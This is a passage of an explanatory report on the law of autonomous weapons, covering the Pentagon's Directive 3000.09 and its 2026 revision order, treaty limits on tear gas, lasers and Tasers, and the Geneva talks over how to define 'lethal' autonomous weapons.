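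Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a gap in responsibility because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. This is a serious problem for a drone that searches a whole area. The argument is less convincing for Zaporizhzhia, where the operators reportedly chose a particular petrol station. Someone who fires a shell at a petrol station doesn't choose the victims either, but can still be held responsible for the decision to attack it.

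Kramer reports that some experts argue instead that future weapons should be required to have AI. A weapon with a camera can check its target before it strikes, while an unguided bomb or an ordinary shell falls on whatever is below. At Minab, software that recognised a playground might have diverted the missiles from the school.

To do that, the software would need to be trained on when to break off an attack as well as what to hit. Arkin's ethical governor was meant to supply such prohibitions, but an army has to want them. In Zaporizhzhia, officials described code for recognising propane tanks but did not report any for avoiding people. Better recognition would have helped that drone find the tanks, but it would not have protected the customers standing next to them.

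## US and international rules on human control and non-lethal force

An American drone that picked its own target, as the Russian one did in Zaporizhzhia, would not break Pentagon policy if the right officials had approved it beforehand. The Pentagon first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that, despite common misreadings, the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each shot.

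### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The central rule in the Department of Defense's 2023 text, as in the 2012 version, is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, long before it fires.

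An officer at the gate might decide at dusk that nobody will have an innocent reason to be on the last 50 metres of road before morning, and switch on a robot that shoots whatever moves there. The officer has exercised judgment about the place, the hours and the likely victims, but no person approves the shot when the robot kills a lost driver at two in the morning. The ICRC doubts that anyone can judge attacks on people so far in advance. The directive sets no minimum level of judgment and leaves the question to senior officials.

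The Pentagon has described its policy as stricter than this, saying in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive also explains how to get autonomous weapons approved, and weapons like the Phalanx gun make it doubtful that the statement describes even past practice accurately.

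The 2023 text also dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). This probably changes little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive does impose demanding conditions. Testers must try each weapon in realistic settings against an adversary who takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. These conditions are meant to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which, according to the glossary, does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

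### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

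The 2023 directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, whether lethal or not, because an operator selects their targets.
- **Supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles**, if they fire by themselves only at equipment and only to stop sudden or massed attacks.
- **Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels**, again only against equipment.
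- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.** Kinetic force comes from a moving object such as a bullet, whereas jamming a radio is non-kinetic.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it had made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text let supervised defensive weapons skip senior review "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text exempts defensive weapons only when they target equipment. Both versions require senior review for weapons that select people, but neither bans them. They treat non-lethal force similarly. An autonomous weapon that jams a drone's radio can skip the review, but one that shocks, burns or dazzles people cannot.

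The 2023 text no longer includes a safeguard for broken radio links. The 2012 version required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles so that they would not pick new targets if communications failed. Under the 2023 text, a robot intended to choose its own targets after losing its link would count as having an autonomous mode and would need review. But the old rule also applied to robots that might do this by accident, since engineers had to rule the behaviour out.

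The directive partly addresses the worry that a new setting could suddenly change how much control a person has over a weapon. A weapon with both a human-approved and an autonomous mode, like the SGR-A1 in Korea, would need review from the start. Commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon or to use it in a way the exemptions don't cover.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials had repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell how often the reviewers refuse approval.

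Hilliker wanted senior commanders to decide whether to use autonomous robots, and the directive gives part of that decision to senior officials. But the reviewers' criteria don't include how local people would react to a mistake. The directive mentions public affairs only where it makes an official responsible for guidance on the subject.

### The directive applied at the gate

The table applies the 2023 rules to three robots that might guard the gate.

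| Robot | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A gun that a person aims and fires by remote control | At most semi-autonomous | No |
| A gun that selects and shoots people by itself | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before use |
| A Taser that selects and shocks people by itself | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before use |

The directive formally gives an autonomous Taser no advantage over an autonomous gun. In practice, the Taser might still face less demanding testing, because the required standard depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and a mistaken shock usually does less harm than a bullet.

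An officer could not avoid the review by ordering the robot to shock anyone who climbs the fence, because a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, not a general class of targets. Axon's ethics board took a similar position when it rejected standing instructions for the company's Taser drone.

The directive may have a loophole for robots that shoot at cars. A supervised robot might shoot by itself at the engines of cars that speed towards a base's gate. Its makers could argue that it needs no senior review because it defends a staffed base against a sudden attack and targets only equipment. The driver could still easily die, as people did in Ramadi after Marines aimed at a car's front grille. The directive relies on a Pentagon dictionary to define equipment and doesn't explain how to treat equipment with a person inside. If the exemption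 applied, senior officials wouldn't have to review the risk to the driver.

A device that stalled the car's engine with a pulse of radio energy would fit the exemption for non-lethal force much better. It could operate without supervision and might stop a car, which a Taser can't, although a stalled car can still roll into the gate. A dazzling laser is different because it targets the driver's eyes. If the Pentagon counts the laser as a weapon, a robot that switches it on by itself needs senior review, whereas one that switches on a floodlight does not. The review requirement would complicate McLain's idea of having autonomous robots warn drivers earlier.

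### A rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new text appears to have become public by early December. Members of Congress may know more, because the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

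The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed". The robot would arguably meet that definition if a supervisor shut it down after it had killed one driver. If the new directive relies on that definition, the Pentagon could require only a human on the loop. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require the Pentagon to delete that requirement either.

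A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update posed to American troops and their allies. He asked what protections there would be if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Just Security described the update as a chance to tighten definitions, because people use the term "autonomous weapons" for several different things.

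The pressure to field more of these weapons is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for its scattered drone programmes to begin operating by October 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon also took coercive measures against one of its suppliers, Anthropic, in February and March, after the company refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

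A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to that article's title. If they became law, they would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

### Tear gas, lasers and Tasers

Two treaties limit which non-lethal weapons an army can use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bars riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare" but allows them for law enforcement. Soldiers therefore may not use tear gas on an enemy trench, even if they could lawfully shell it.

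One reason for the ban on tear gas in war is that troops under a cloud of gas can't quickly tell whether it is tear gas or nerve agent, so they may retaliate with something worse. Another is that armies have used tear gas to make killing easier, as American forces did in Vietnam when they drove fighters out of bunkers and into the open. The ban would cover McLain's proposal to drive enemy fighters into "kill boxes" with non-lethal weapons if the weapon were tear gas.

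The United States reads the treaty's ban on using riot control agents in war more narrowly than many other countries do. Under a 1975 executive order, the president can allow troops to use agents such as tear gas defensively in war to save lives, for example against rioting prisoners or when attackers hide behind civilians. On that reading, a robot could use tear gas on a crowd that concealed gunmen, but an ally might consider this a breach of the treaty.

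Stronger chemicals can kill even when they are labelled "non-lethal". In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding more than 800 people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Nobody could control how much each person breathed in or get medical help to all of them in time.

The other treaty is a 1995 protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies using other lasers must take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness. The green dazzlers used in Iraq were allowed because their purpose was temporary glare, even though they could injure eyes at close range. The Marines planned to use a laser that dims when someone comes too near, which is the sort of precaution the protocol requires.

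Neither treaty makes an exception for weapons that kill fewer people than bullets would, so a commander could not defend using a blinding laser on the grounds that the victims survived.

No treaty bans Tasers by name. Their compressed gas only launches the darts, so they are not chemical weapons. The general law of war still applies, including the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Soldiers may not shoot an enemy who is incapacitated and defenceless, so if a Taser works on a fighter, they should normally capture that person. But the law does not generally require them to try a Taser on an enemy fighter before shooting.

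The rules are stricter for people already in custody, since shocks can amount to torture. In 2007 the UN Committee against Torture told Portugal it was concerned that one Taser model caused pain severe enough to be a form of torture. A Taser robot's short range would matter less in a prison camp than in most places, but an army that used one there would need tight limits on repeated shocks.

### The Geneva talks

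The laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. A formal group of experts took over the discussions in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement.

Drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combined "judgement", which the United States preferred, with "control", which supporters of a treaty wanted. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in the Pentagon's directive. An army that approves every shot and one that only marks the area where its weapons may fire could both claim to comply.

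About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States opposes a ban and argues that automatic targeting can be more accurate and spare civilians. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also lists Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom among the countries that by 2023 had resisted negotiating a binding treaty.

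Many more countries want some rules on autonomous weapons than want a complete ban. In November 2025, more than 150 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution meant to lead to negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States has preferred a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by late 2024.

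The convention's review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), governments were to discuss a possible basis for a future agreement. Two days after the conference ended, Overton (2026) wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that 13 years of UN talks had failed to produce binding rules. Armies must still follow the law of war, but no treaty specifically requires a person to approve a robot's shot.

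Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Geneva forum, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, so that no single country could block the text. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might also leave out the armies most likely to use them.

### Would "lethal" include a Taser?

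The Geneva talks are officially about *lethal* autonomous weapons. A robot with a Taser falls outside the rules if "lethal" means designed to kill, but inside them if it means able to kill, because Tasers occasionally kill people.

American law has the same ambiguity. Through 2029, Congress requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive uses a broader definition that includes non-lethal force. An autonomous Taser could therefore go through senior review under the directive but be left out of the report to Congress.

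The table compares four definitions of the weapons a treaty would cover. China's definition comes from a paper it submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018.

| Definition | Autonomous gun | Autonomous Taser |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross: selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention | Covered | Covered |
| Pentagon: selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Covered | Covered |
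| Designed to kill, and selects and attacks targets by itself | Covered | Not covered |
| China: lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn by itself | Covered only if it meets every condition | Not covered |

A definition based on force is harder to evade than one based on lethality. If the definition depended on lethality, a manufacturer could call a weapon non-lethal even if it often caused serious injuries. The legal status of a robot with the Army's experimental gun mount could also change each time it switched between lethal and non-lethal rounds, which would be strange. If the moral objection is to a machine choosing which people to hurt, it applies to electric shocks as well as bullets, though less strongly.

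Narrower definitions focus on the gravest harm, and more governments might accept them. They would also let armies experiment with robots whose mistakes people usually survive. But China's definition is so narrow that a ban based on it would make governments give up almost no useful weapons, since few armies want a weapon they can't stop.

On 3 December 2026, the Red Cross's law blog published ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a new call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The principle in its title clearly applies to an autonomous gun, but less directly to an autonomous Taser, because a machine firing a Taser usually decides who will be in pain rather than who will die. A ban that combined the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons with its rule against targeting people would still cover both.

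In the simple model of Hilliker's remedies, an autonomous non-lethal weapon killed fewer harmless people than a gun that needed human approval to fire. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid the less deadly weapon and allow the gun.

Supporters of the ban could answer that an army doesn't have to choose between these two, because it can also require human approval for the Taser. Because the Taser has a short range, waiting for approval often does no harm. This answer is weaker where the enemy jams the radio link, because the robot then can't fire its Taser and the soldiers behind it have to rely on their rifles.
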